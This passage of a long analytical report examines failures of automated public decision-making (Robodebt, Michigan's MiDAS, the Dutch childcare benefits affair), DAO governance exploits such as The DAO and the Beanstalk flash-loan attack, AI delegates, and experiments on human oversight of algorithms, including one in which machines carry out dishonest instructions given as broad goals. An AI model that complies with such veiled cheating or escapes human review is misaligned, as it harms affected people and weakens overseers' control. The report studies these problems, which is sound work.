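Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law required the government to use people's actual fortnightly earnings. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop it. By early March, the version for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

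The Royal Commission found in 2023 that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

People could appeal to a tribunal, which ruled many times that averaging was not a valid basis for a debt. But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. The Commission concluded that by early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then. Instead, the human services minister at the time used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power.

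The government ended the scheme in November 2019, the same month some of the people affected began a class action. The first settlement, in 2021, provided about A$112 million. The Commission then released thousands of documents, which the claimants used to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim never went to trial, so no court has decided whether any official was personally at fault.

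In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who paid a debt based on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which may award them more. Some bereaved relatives can also claim if Robodebt contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. The last payments are due by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

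The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan made a similar mistake with wages. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to handle claims and detect fraud. According to a state report cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), the system was designed to run "without human intervention".

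In many cases the agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims benefit for the remaining eight. His wages average $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so he appears to have hidden $500 in every week he claimed. The agency would treat this as fraud, a more serious accusation than an overpayment.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Government Technology reports that the agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while MiDAS ran without human backup.

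The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which people had played some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). This 47.5 percent error rate was still high, but much lower than the rate for findings made without human involvement.

Averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed it as a way of showing that someone had worked in a particular week. An employee who carefully followed the agency's rule would still have accused innocent people. But a reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent, because the agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, which the agency often had trouble getting. The remaining reversals, about 1,900, made up 13 percent of the cases reviewed.

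Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify the people it accused, so many couldn't appeal in time. Only 8 percent of the appeals that went ahead confirmed fraud. Appealed cases aren't a representative sample, but the state's own review produced nearly the same result.

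Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and had trained staff make them instead. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Compensation took longer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that the claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the time limit ran from when the agency took their money, not from when it made the fraud finding. In 2022 the court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn. Bridge Michigan reports that the state also chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS, under a $78 million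 contract.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people did much more of the work themselves. The tax authority has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005. While the law was in preparation, the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet argued, in effect, that the benefits office had to operate like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

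Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in allowance over a year but failed to pay €400 of her own share. Under what became known as the all-or-nothing approach, the tax authority could demand the entire €10,000, even though she had already spent it on childcare. A missing signature could have the same result. If officials decided she had acted with malice or gross negligence, they denied her a personal repayment plan, so she had to pay about €417 a month for two years. Parents who couldn't pay might lose their cars or homes.

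The law did not require the strict approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that officials could reduce the allowance and judge each case separately, but added that the strict approach was "arguable". The tax authority chose that approach, and the Council of State allowed it. For years afterwards, officials treated the court's rulings as proof that they had no alternative.

The tax authority also used software to decide which applications to check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a model trained on past correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider, to give each application a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by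 hand, but couldn't see why the model had selected them. A high score could delay payment and lead to demands for more documents.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority found this discriminatory, and IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that it then fined the tax authority for unlawfully processing nationality data. The tax authority had removed the indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors.

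People also chose suspects in a discriminatory way. A special team investigated childcare organisations and childminder agencies, and the tax authority sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used a particular organisation or agency. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, in which they assumed that 80 percent of these parents were in the wrong and accepted the risk to the other 20 percent. The parliamentary committee found no figures to support this ratio.

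Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published odds ratios comparing how often the risk model and the special team each selected people of foreign descent with how often they selected other people. In 2014 the ratio was 8.39 for the model and 16.10 for the team's investigations. At these ratios, if each had selected 1 in 100 other people, the model would have selected about 8 in 100 people of foreign descent and the team about 14.

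Parents who objected often waited a long time, and the officials who handled objections were not independent of those who made the first decision. Ministers received warnings but saw them as isolated cases. In March 2017 a coordinator in the benefits office wrote a memo admitting errors and arguing for compensation, but nobody passed it to the responsible minister. The National Ombudsman published a critical report that August, but the tax authority continued compulsory debt collection until parliament insisted that it stop in November 2019. The Council of State had abandoned its support for the all-or-nothing approach the month before.

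The affair brought down Mark Rutte's third cabinet in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2023). A second parliamentary inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts, and said that the patterns behind the affair persisted (Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024). It also criticised financial incentives. The benefits office had received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the cost each year by reducing wrongful payments, which gave it a reason to keep finding fraud.

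By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. Payments totalled more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

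Poor records have also led to disputes over the compensation. The newspaper NRC reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) rejects this, explaining that postal records can show the tax authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. More than 20,000 parents have claimed for further losses, and the government hopes to finish paying them by the end of 2027.

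### The Minab school strike

A much more recent case is still disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that a UN mission reported 157 deaths and attributed the strike to the United States. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a person made the final decision. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as well as over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September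 2026). An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and US lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Even if a person approved the strike, we would need to know what information they had and how long they had to check it.

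### Was the software to blame?

Ministers and managers may have caused these disasters by choosing unlawful or harsh policies that the software only carried out. This is largely true of the Dutch affair. Officials adopted the all-or-nothing approach before they had the risk model, and clerks with paper files could have applied it just as cruelly. The special team's record also suggests that removing the model would not have ended the discrimination.

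The same is true of much of Robodebt. The government had legal advice against income averaging before the scheme started, and ministers could have ended it at any time. But automation let the department demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without an officer checking each debt first. If officers had needed to see payslips before claiming a debt, they would have found that many of the debts did not exist. The policy would still have been unlawful, but it would have cost more to run and probably harmed fewer people.

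Michigan offers the best evidence that automation itself caused harm, because the same agency made fraud findings with and without human involvement. The error rate was 93 percent without it and 47.5 percent with it, which suggests that people caught some mistakes. But the cases were not randomly assigned, and the automated ones may have been weaker to begin with. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of managers' decision to let it make accusations unsupervised.

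Robodebt is weak evidence for the theory that authority passes to software without anyone deciding it. Cabinet approved the scheme and ministers defended it in public, so they kept the final say but used it badly. The Dutch affair is a better example of gradual drift, because officials and judges each relied on the other until a choice looked like a legal requirement. But in that case authority drifted mainly between human institutions rather than to software.

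Both histories are evidence against relying only on keeping a person in charge. The Australian tribunal could correct individual debts, but its rulings didn't make the department change its method. To protect people who never appeal, an agency has to recheck every case in which it used a method that a tribunal has ruled against. The hardship office could adopt this rule for its own software. If a tribunal found that the agent had misread one self-employed applicant's income, the office would reopen the other refusals that depended on the same reading.

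### How common are such failures?

Public inquiries can compel ministers to testify and obtain internal memos, so they are good at explaining how control failed. They can't show how often it fails, because governments set them up after scandals. The Dutch benefits office will pay about 8.3 million allowances in 2026, according to another July letter from the Dutch Ministry of Finance, and no inquiry will examine the ones paid correctly and on time. Smaller failures may also escape attention, especially if the people harmed do not realise that a decision was wrong.

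A failure rate is hard to calculate even for one programme. The 43,753 recognised victims of the Dutch childcare allowance programme equal 7.5 percent of the roughly 583,000 households receiving the allowance when the data protection authority investigated. The true share is lower, because the victims received the allowance over many years and far more than 583,000 families must have claimed it in that time. The victim count also includes families harmed by decisions in which software had no part.

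Bovens and Zouridis studied a Dutch student grant system whose software decided ordinary applications for years. The system had faults, but their study describes nothing on the scale of Robodebt.

DUO, the successor to the Dutch student grant agency, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised because these checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background.

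Automation therefore worked much better for paying grants than for choosing whom to suspect. All three benefit scandals also involved accusing people or taking money back. These cases are too few to prove that payments are safer to automate, but one plausible reason for the difference is that an office that overpays someone bears the first loss itself, while a person who receives a false demand may lose the rent money before anyone looks at her case. The hardship office could therefore let software approve the clearest payments, but require an officer to obtain evidence of an overpayment before demanding any money back.

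## Organisations governed by smart contracts

In all three benefit scandals, officials could have stopped the software. Some online organisations have tried to do without such officials by putting their money and rules under the control of smart contracts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract acts automatically once its conditions are met, and no single person can overrule it unless its code allows this.

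An organisation governed by smart contracts is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. If the hardship office became one, its members would hold governance tokens, which, unlike an agent's token, can be traded and carry votes. A member could propose paying an applicant $2,000 and attach the code for the payment. If members voted with enough tokens to meet a minimum, called the quorum, and most of those tokens favoured the proposal, the contract would send the money without a director's signature.

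Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, identify two features that DAOs share. Token holders can amend the governance contract themselves, and they decide by referendum instead of appointing managers. These features make DAOs a good test of how far an institution can rely on machine-readable rules. Their records are also public, so researchers can study ordinary DAOs as well as the ones that failed.

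### The DAO

The DAO, the best-known early example, was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016 (Morris, 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*). According to its website, no explanation or other document could add to the obligations in the fund's code.

Members had to split off a "child DAO" and go through several waiting periods before they could withdraw their money. The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer had publicly warned people not to use The DAO. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares its flaw to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance. A customer with $100 could withdraw it, then withdraw another $100 before the machine recorded the first withdrawal.

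In June 2016 an attacker exploited this flaw, using the procedure meant to let dissatisfied members leave, and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a child DAO. The ether was worth roughly $60 million, about a third of the fund.

An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, denied that this was theft. The writer claimed to have studied the code, found that it rewarded splitting with extra ether, and collected the reward. This argument depends on the idea that "code is law", meaning that the parties agreed to whatever the code permits. The obvious reply is that no investor meant to agree to this, but someone would have to consult something other than the code to establish what investors meant, and The DAO had no court or manager with the authority to do that.

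The DAO's waiting periods at least gave people time to argue. According to *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016), by Ethereum's creator, the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days. One proposal was to freeze the ether, and another was to return it through a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's own rules.

In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single entity, including the foundation, could decide whether to fork. The developers used an informal poll of ether holders to set the default in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, but the people who ran the network's computers could still choose either version.

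On 20 July the new version moved about 12 million ether into a contract that repaid The DAO's investors. The old rules did not allow this transfer. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners, who add new entries to the ledger, were working on the new version. That figure overstates support for the change, because miners who opposed it still had a financial reason to follow the majority.

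A minority kept the old ledger and named it Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016), they complained that the poll was unrepresentative and that its organisers had first called it unofficial. They also asked who could judge right and wrong in a global community with many different laws and beliefs. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) raised the concern that smart contracts might be no better than paper ones if people could reverse them. In *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, Burns (2025) still defends "code is law" as a moral commitment. Sirer puts the old chain's market value at far less than 1 percent of Ethereum's, though this doesn't show which side was right.

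When the code produced a result that most participants found unacceptable, they appealed to an authority outside the code, which Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, called "the community consensus". But no rule specified who belonged to the community or how many of them had to agree. Ethereum Classic also relies on human judgement. Its principles permit changes that fix faults in the blockchain itself, so someone has to decide whether a fault lies there or in a program that runs on it.

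The fork did not create a lasting agreement to intervene in such cases. About three years later, The Defiant reported a poll that asked how much ether would have to be at stake to justify a similar rescue. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63 percent said intervention is never acceptable.

### Beanstalk

The DAO's software arguably malfunctioned, because it paid out the same balance repeatedly. Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, lost its money through a vote that followed its rules. Beanstalk's documentation describes its governance until April 2022 as "entirely on-chain and autonomous". Under its emergency procedure, a proposal could take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it.

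An attacker submitted a proposal to Beanstalk that looked like a donation to Ukraine but contained hidden code, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). After 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within a single blockchain transaction or the whole transaction fails. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that the loan gave the attacker about 80 percent of the voting power. In the same transaction, the attacker cast the votes, passed the proposal and transferred Beanstalk's funds. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at around $76 million.

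Beanstalk's members clearly had not chosen to give away their money, even though the proposal had the required majority and the attacker had waited the required time. The rules treated tokens as evidence of a stake in the organisation, but the attacker had borrowed them for a single transaction and had no such stake. The other members also had little chance to understand what the proposal would do.

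Someone who believes that good procedure makes decisions legitimate could fairly answer that this procedure was a bad one. But that judgement relies on a standard outside Beanstalk's code, such as Danaher's requirement that people be able to understand a decision and take part in it. Programmers can add a rule against borrowed votes once they recognise the problem, but they can't be sure they have anticipated the next problem.

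Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) describes how the development team shut off governance by hand. Beanstalk later moved voting off the blockchain and gave nine people the job of carrying out the results, with any five able to act. According to Beanstalk's documentation, these signers check that each proposal does what it claims, but they are not meant to have decision-making power. In practice they need some, because a signer who refuses to carry out a deceptive proposal must first decide that it is deceptive.

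### Who votes

Even without an attack, a few people often have most of the influence. Token holders can assign their votes to a delegate, who may be better informed and more willing to read proposals. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) report the following medians across 54 DAOs.

| Measure | Median DAO |
|---|---|
| Votes cast on recent proposals, as a share of all tokens | 4.3% |
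| Delegated votes held by the largest delegate | 42% |
| Delegated votes held by the ten largest delegates | 98% |
| Delegates needed to hold more than half of delegated votes | 2 |

The largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in 24 of the 38 DAOs for which Madhwal and colleagues could calculate this. In a DAO with 100 million tokens and a quorum of 4 million, for example, a delegate with 5 million votes could meet the quorum alone, although other voters could still defeat the proposal. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined.

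These figures leave out DAOs that vote only off the blockchain, but other studies have found similar patterns. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research in which participation averaged 6.3 percent and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which project insiders had enough votes to control about 66 of them without outside support.

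Pahari and colleagues attribute part of the concentration to safeguards. Many DAOs make holders register their tokens before they vote, partly to exclude tokens that the organisation owns. In 32 of the 36 DAOs in the sample that required registration, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. Some DAOs also make voters lock up their tokens for a set period. That would stop someone from voting with a flash loan, but it also discourages voting by ordinary holders who may want to sell.

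Two delegates can end up in charge without anyone deciding that they should, because each token holder may find it easier to delegate or not to vote. This makes DAOs one of the few places where researchers can measure something like authority drift. Madhwal and colleagues caution that concentrated votes do not prove that large delegates coordinate or abuse their position.

### AI delegates

AI agents could read the proposals that token holders ignore. The NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out three products: a dashboard in late 2025 to help people decide, an agent in early 2026 to vote on their behalf, and an agent a few months later to coordinate them. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes going further by having AI agents represent different groups of stakeholders and make the decisions without human involvement.

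These are plans, and there is much less evidence about agents in use. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found a wide gap between what vendors advertised and what organisations had adopted. It could not verify any deployment of agents that recommend changes to voting rules.

*DAO-AI* (2025) simulated an AI agent voting on DAO proposals, and the agent's votes matched the final outcome about 93 percent of the time, more often than the average human voter's did. This suggests that an agent can follow a DAO's business, but matching outcomes is a weak test of whether it represents someone's wishes. If 93 of 100 proposals passed, a program that always voted yes would score just as well. Where a few large delegates determine the outcome, an agent that matches it is agreeing with them, perhaps against the wishes of the person it represents.

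AI delegates could raise turnout while concentrating influence further. Suppose people vote 4 percent of a DAO's tokens and AI delegates begin voting another 20 percent. If three-quarters of the AI votes depend on the same model, that model influences 15 percent of all tokens, almost four times the share that people vote themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* proposes limiting AI agents to a fixed share of total voting power, but reports that no DAO currently does so. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because a blockchain account does not show whether a person or a program controls it. A token holder can revoke her agent's authority, but she may not notice when she should if she appointed the agent to avoid following the votes.

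### Written constitutions instead of fixed code

In the February 2026 essay *Constitutional agents for online governance*, media scholar Nathan Schneider reconsiders whether fixed code should be the foundation of online governance. He objects to "implicit feudalism", in which the people who run a server or a group chat rule its members with little accountability. He used to think the remedy was a fixed rule system. Communities could attach modules for elections or randomly chosen juries, and the software would carry out the decisions without relying on the goodwill of technical staff.

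That approach attracted fewer communities than he had hoped. People found ways to exploit clear rules, and complicated systems gave power back to technical experts. He now suggests, reluctantly, that a community could write a constitution in ordinary language and have an AI agent apply it. The constitution could contain both exact voting thresholds and a description of the community's values.

Two developments influenced him. Anthropic, the AI company, guides its Claude models with a constitution of nearly 30,000 words instead of a long list of commands. Users of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, were having agents manage technical systems from plain-language instructions, sometimes with chaotic results.

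A constitutional agent might have protected Beanstalk. If the constitution had prohibited using the treasury for private gain, an agent that examined the whole proposal could have noticed that the donation was false. But the attacker could have written the proposal to deceive the agent as well. Schneider cautions that models have biases from their training and give varying answers to the same instructions, and that managing the agent may take as much effort as it saves. He thinks a well-written constitution could compensate for the biases, but he has not tested this. Replacing the model could also change the rules without a vote, as with the hardship office's agent.

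Schneider suggests that a supermajority of members could override the agent. This would be a real check only if software separate from the agent counted the votes and carried out the result. Otherwise the members would depend on the agent to enforce a decision against itself. Fixed code therefore seems worth keeping at least for replacing the agent, even if the agent interprets everything else.

### Lessons for states

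People who opposed the Ethereum fork could keep using the old chain, and dissatisfied DAO members can often sell their tokens, but someone whose hardship application is refused can't choose to live under the state's old rules. A government that cited "community consensus" to set aside its own law would therefore have a weaker justification than Ethereum's developers did. The turnout figures are also a poor guide to how citizens would behave, because citizens have equal votes while most DAOs give more votes to people with more tokens.

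States have an advantage too, because their courts and legislatures already have recognised authority to correct a bad result. If the hardship office paid people through a contract with The DAO's flaw, a court could order the recipient to repay the money without anyone rewriting the ledger.

The most directly applicable lesson is to decide in advance who can intervene. Madhwal and colleagues describe how Aave, a lending service, paused the affected markets after a vulnerability was discovered in 2023, then left the recovery to its ordinary governance process. Compound, another lending service, had more trouble in 2021, when its members approved an upgrade that gave out tokens by mistake. The correction had to go through the same slow approval process, and a power to pause the system might not have recovered tokens already sent.

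Madhwal and colleagues recommend judging an emergency power by what it covers, what triggers it, how long it lasts and whether ordinary members can review it. The hardship office could let its director pause automated payments for a day but not redirect them. It could also require her to explain each pause to a tribunal. It would need officers who could pay urgent claims by hand during the pause.

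## Experiments on people who supervise or instruct software

A director who can pause automated payments has to notice a problem before she can use that power. In controlled experiments, researchers have tested whether people notice such problems by asking them to judge cases with and without advice from software. Much of this work concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A hardship officer with this bias would approve the agent's refusal even though the payslip on her screen showed that the agent had misread it.

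### Telling good advice from bad

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 1,156 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would miss their court date or face a new arrest. Another 732 people predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each participant read short profiles of 40 real people and gave a risk between 0 and 100 percent, in steps of 10. Green and Chen knew what had actually happened, so they could score each prediction:

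score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A participant who predicted a 30 percent chance of a violation scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant complied and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if the defendant did not.

Green and Chen randomly gave participants one of six versions of the task.

| Version | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile alone |
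| Prediction | The profile and an algorithm's estimate of the risk |
| Default | The same, with the algorithm's estimate already filled in as the answer |
| Update | The profile alone, then the algorithm's estimate and a chance to change the answer |
| Explanation | The algorithm's estimate and the main factors behind it |
| Feedback | The algorithm's estimate and, after each answer, the true outcome |

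Every kind of help except feedback reliably made predictions more accurate than the baseline. The update version, in which people decided before seeing the advice, worked best for both defendants and loans.

The predictions were still poor. In predictions about defendants, participants averaged 0.768 and the algorithm scored 0.803. About 32 percent of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of release, so answering 30 percent every time would have scored about 0.78, slightly better than the average participant.

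Participants could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's in any of the versions, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. They also responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had already found that such advice raised people's estimates of risk more for black defendants than for white ones. These failings are serious because a reviewer's main purpose is to catch the software's mistakes.

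An algorithm's advice can also change how people balance competing aims. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 people decide whether to release defendants or grant government home improvement loans. They separated participants' estimates of risk from their willingness to accept it. With the advice, participants became more cautious about loans at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 percent. They also became more sensitive to differences in risk between defendants, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent.

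If hardship officers saw a fraud score beside each application, they might refuse more people even if the statute and their instructions stayed the same. An 8.3 percent cut to $50,000 in daily payments would be $4,150, or about two maximum payments.

### Do people defer to machines?

Deference to software is a special problem only if people follow software more readily than they would follow a human adviser. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether they do in three Dutch experiments on renewing teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

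In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more inclined to follow advice from the algorithm than from the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result but also showed selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

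The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between officials and the public.

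*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found instead, across six experiments, that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Other studies that Green and Chen review found that people discounted an algorithm's advice and forgave its mistakes less easily than a person's. The results may differ because the Dutch participants had evidence against the advice in front of them. The Dutch experiments also don't show that people review software well, because participants could have trusted the algorithm and the expert equally, and both too much.

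*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined whether professionals prevent discrimination when they oversee software. The 1,411 participants, human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, made hiring and lending decisions after receiving recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. According to a summary by the Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025), they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice.

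The reviewers' decisions were less biased by gender when the AI system was fair, so the reviewers did not offset the effect of the choice of software. Gaudeul and colleagues also report that participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

An institution that relies on human review needs reviewers who follow good advice more often than bad. It can tolerate some uncertainty about whether people prefer machines to human advisers. Neither Green and Chen's participants nor the European professionals reliably followed good advice more often than bad, but Green and Chen cite evidence that experts at work do override some mistaken predictions.

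### Making review work better

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm their systems do. Under his alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. It could go ahead only after the public approved the plan through a democratic process.

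This places the burden of proof correctly, because a requirement for human review is easy to write but may achieve little. The experiments don't show, however, that agencies should remove reviewers. A reviewer who catches only some errors still helps the people whose cases she corrects, and she can also listen to applicants and reopen cases.

The best-supported remedy in Green and Chen's work is to have people make their own decision before they see the algorithm's advice, although even then people did not learn when to trust the algorithm. This approach saves officers little time, so the hardship office could use it only for a random sample of cases and for the refusals that would do the most harm.

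Some courts treat an algorithm's recommendation as the default and make judges justify departing from it. Green and Chen tested a prefilled answer but not a duty to justify changing it, so the effect of that duty is harder to assess. Requiring reasons only for disagreement probably encourages agreement, because agreeing takes less work. An office could avoid this by requiring a short reason for every refusal, whether or not the officer agrees with the software.

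Green and Chen's six versions also didn't include smaller caseloads or seeded errors, which are known mistakes an office puts in its officers' queue. The hardship office could test both on its own staff. If it seeded five errors a day for twenty days and officers found 60 of the 100, their true detection rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. The office could then halve the caseload of some randomly chosen officers and see whether they found more. It would need to make sure no seeded error reached a real applicant.

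### What the laboratory leaves out

Green and Chen paid participants $2 plus a bonus of up to five cents for each prediction, so a careless answer about a defendant cost them almost nothing. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) reports another online experiment, in which participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases and did not anchor their answers on the algorithm's predictions. The paper also notes that judges' decisions depend partly on matters unrelated to the chance of another arrest.

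Laboratory tasks leave out the career, workload and legal pressures that officials face. An official who wrongly overrides the software may have to explain herself, whereas she can blame the system if she follows a wrong recommendation. A heavy workload would also push her to agree. Her legal duty to consider each case and the possibility that a tribunal will question her push her the other way. It is hard to predict which pressures would prevail.

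Courts provide some evidence from real work. Green and Chen report that judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants and relied on it less over time. Judges may have expected more criticism for releasing someone who then committed a crime than for detaining someone harmless. They kept the final say, but the reform did not produce the lasting increase in releases that its supporters wanted.

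Green and Chen argue that experiments on lay people are still informative, because judges and financial professionals share many of the same biases. The experiments are probably best for rejecting a weak form of review before an agency adopts it, but they can't establish the error rate for a particular office. Their experiments used simple risk scores, whereas a current AI agent can give the officer a well-written argument that cites the applicant's documents. Checking that argument is a different task from deciding whether to trust a risk score of 40 percent.

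### Instructing a machine to cheat

People can also misuse their authority over software by asking it to do something they would hesitate to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the main task, participants roll a die and report the result, earning as many cents as the number they report. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a 6 earns 60 cents.

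In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. They could instruct the machine in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose what the machine would report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Example data | Trained the machine on honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports | About 50% |
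| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions reduce the moral discomfort of cheating, because people can profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. This addresses the possible objection that a dial setting is harder to classify as honest or dishonest than an explicit rule.

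The sums were tiny, and a public official would have more to gain from dishonesty and more to lose if caught. The results are still a reason to be wary of broad goals. A director under pressure to save money might never write "refuse people who are unlikely to appeal", but she might tell an agent to "reduce unnecessary spending" and avoid asking how it did so. An auditor could find the explicit rule and ask who wrote it, whereas the broad goal would give the director a ready excuse.

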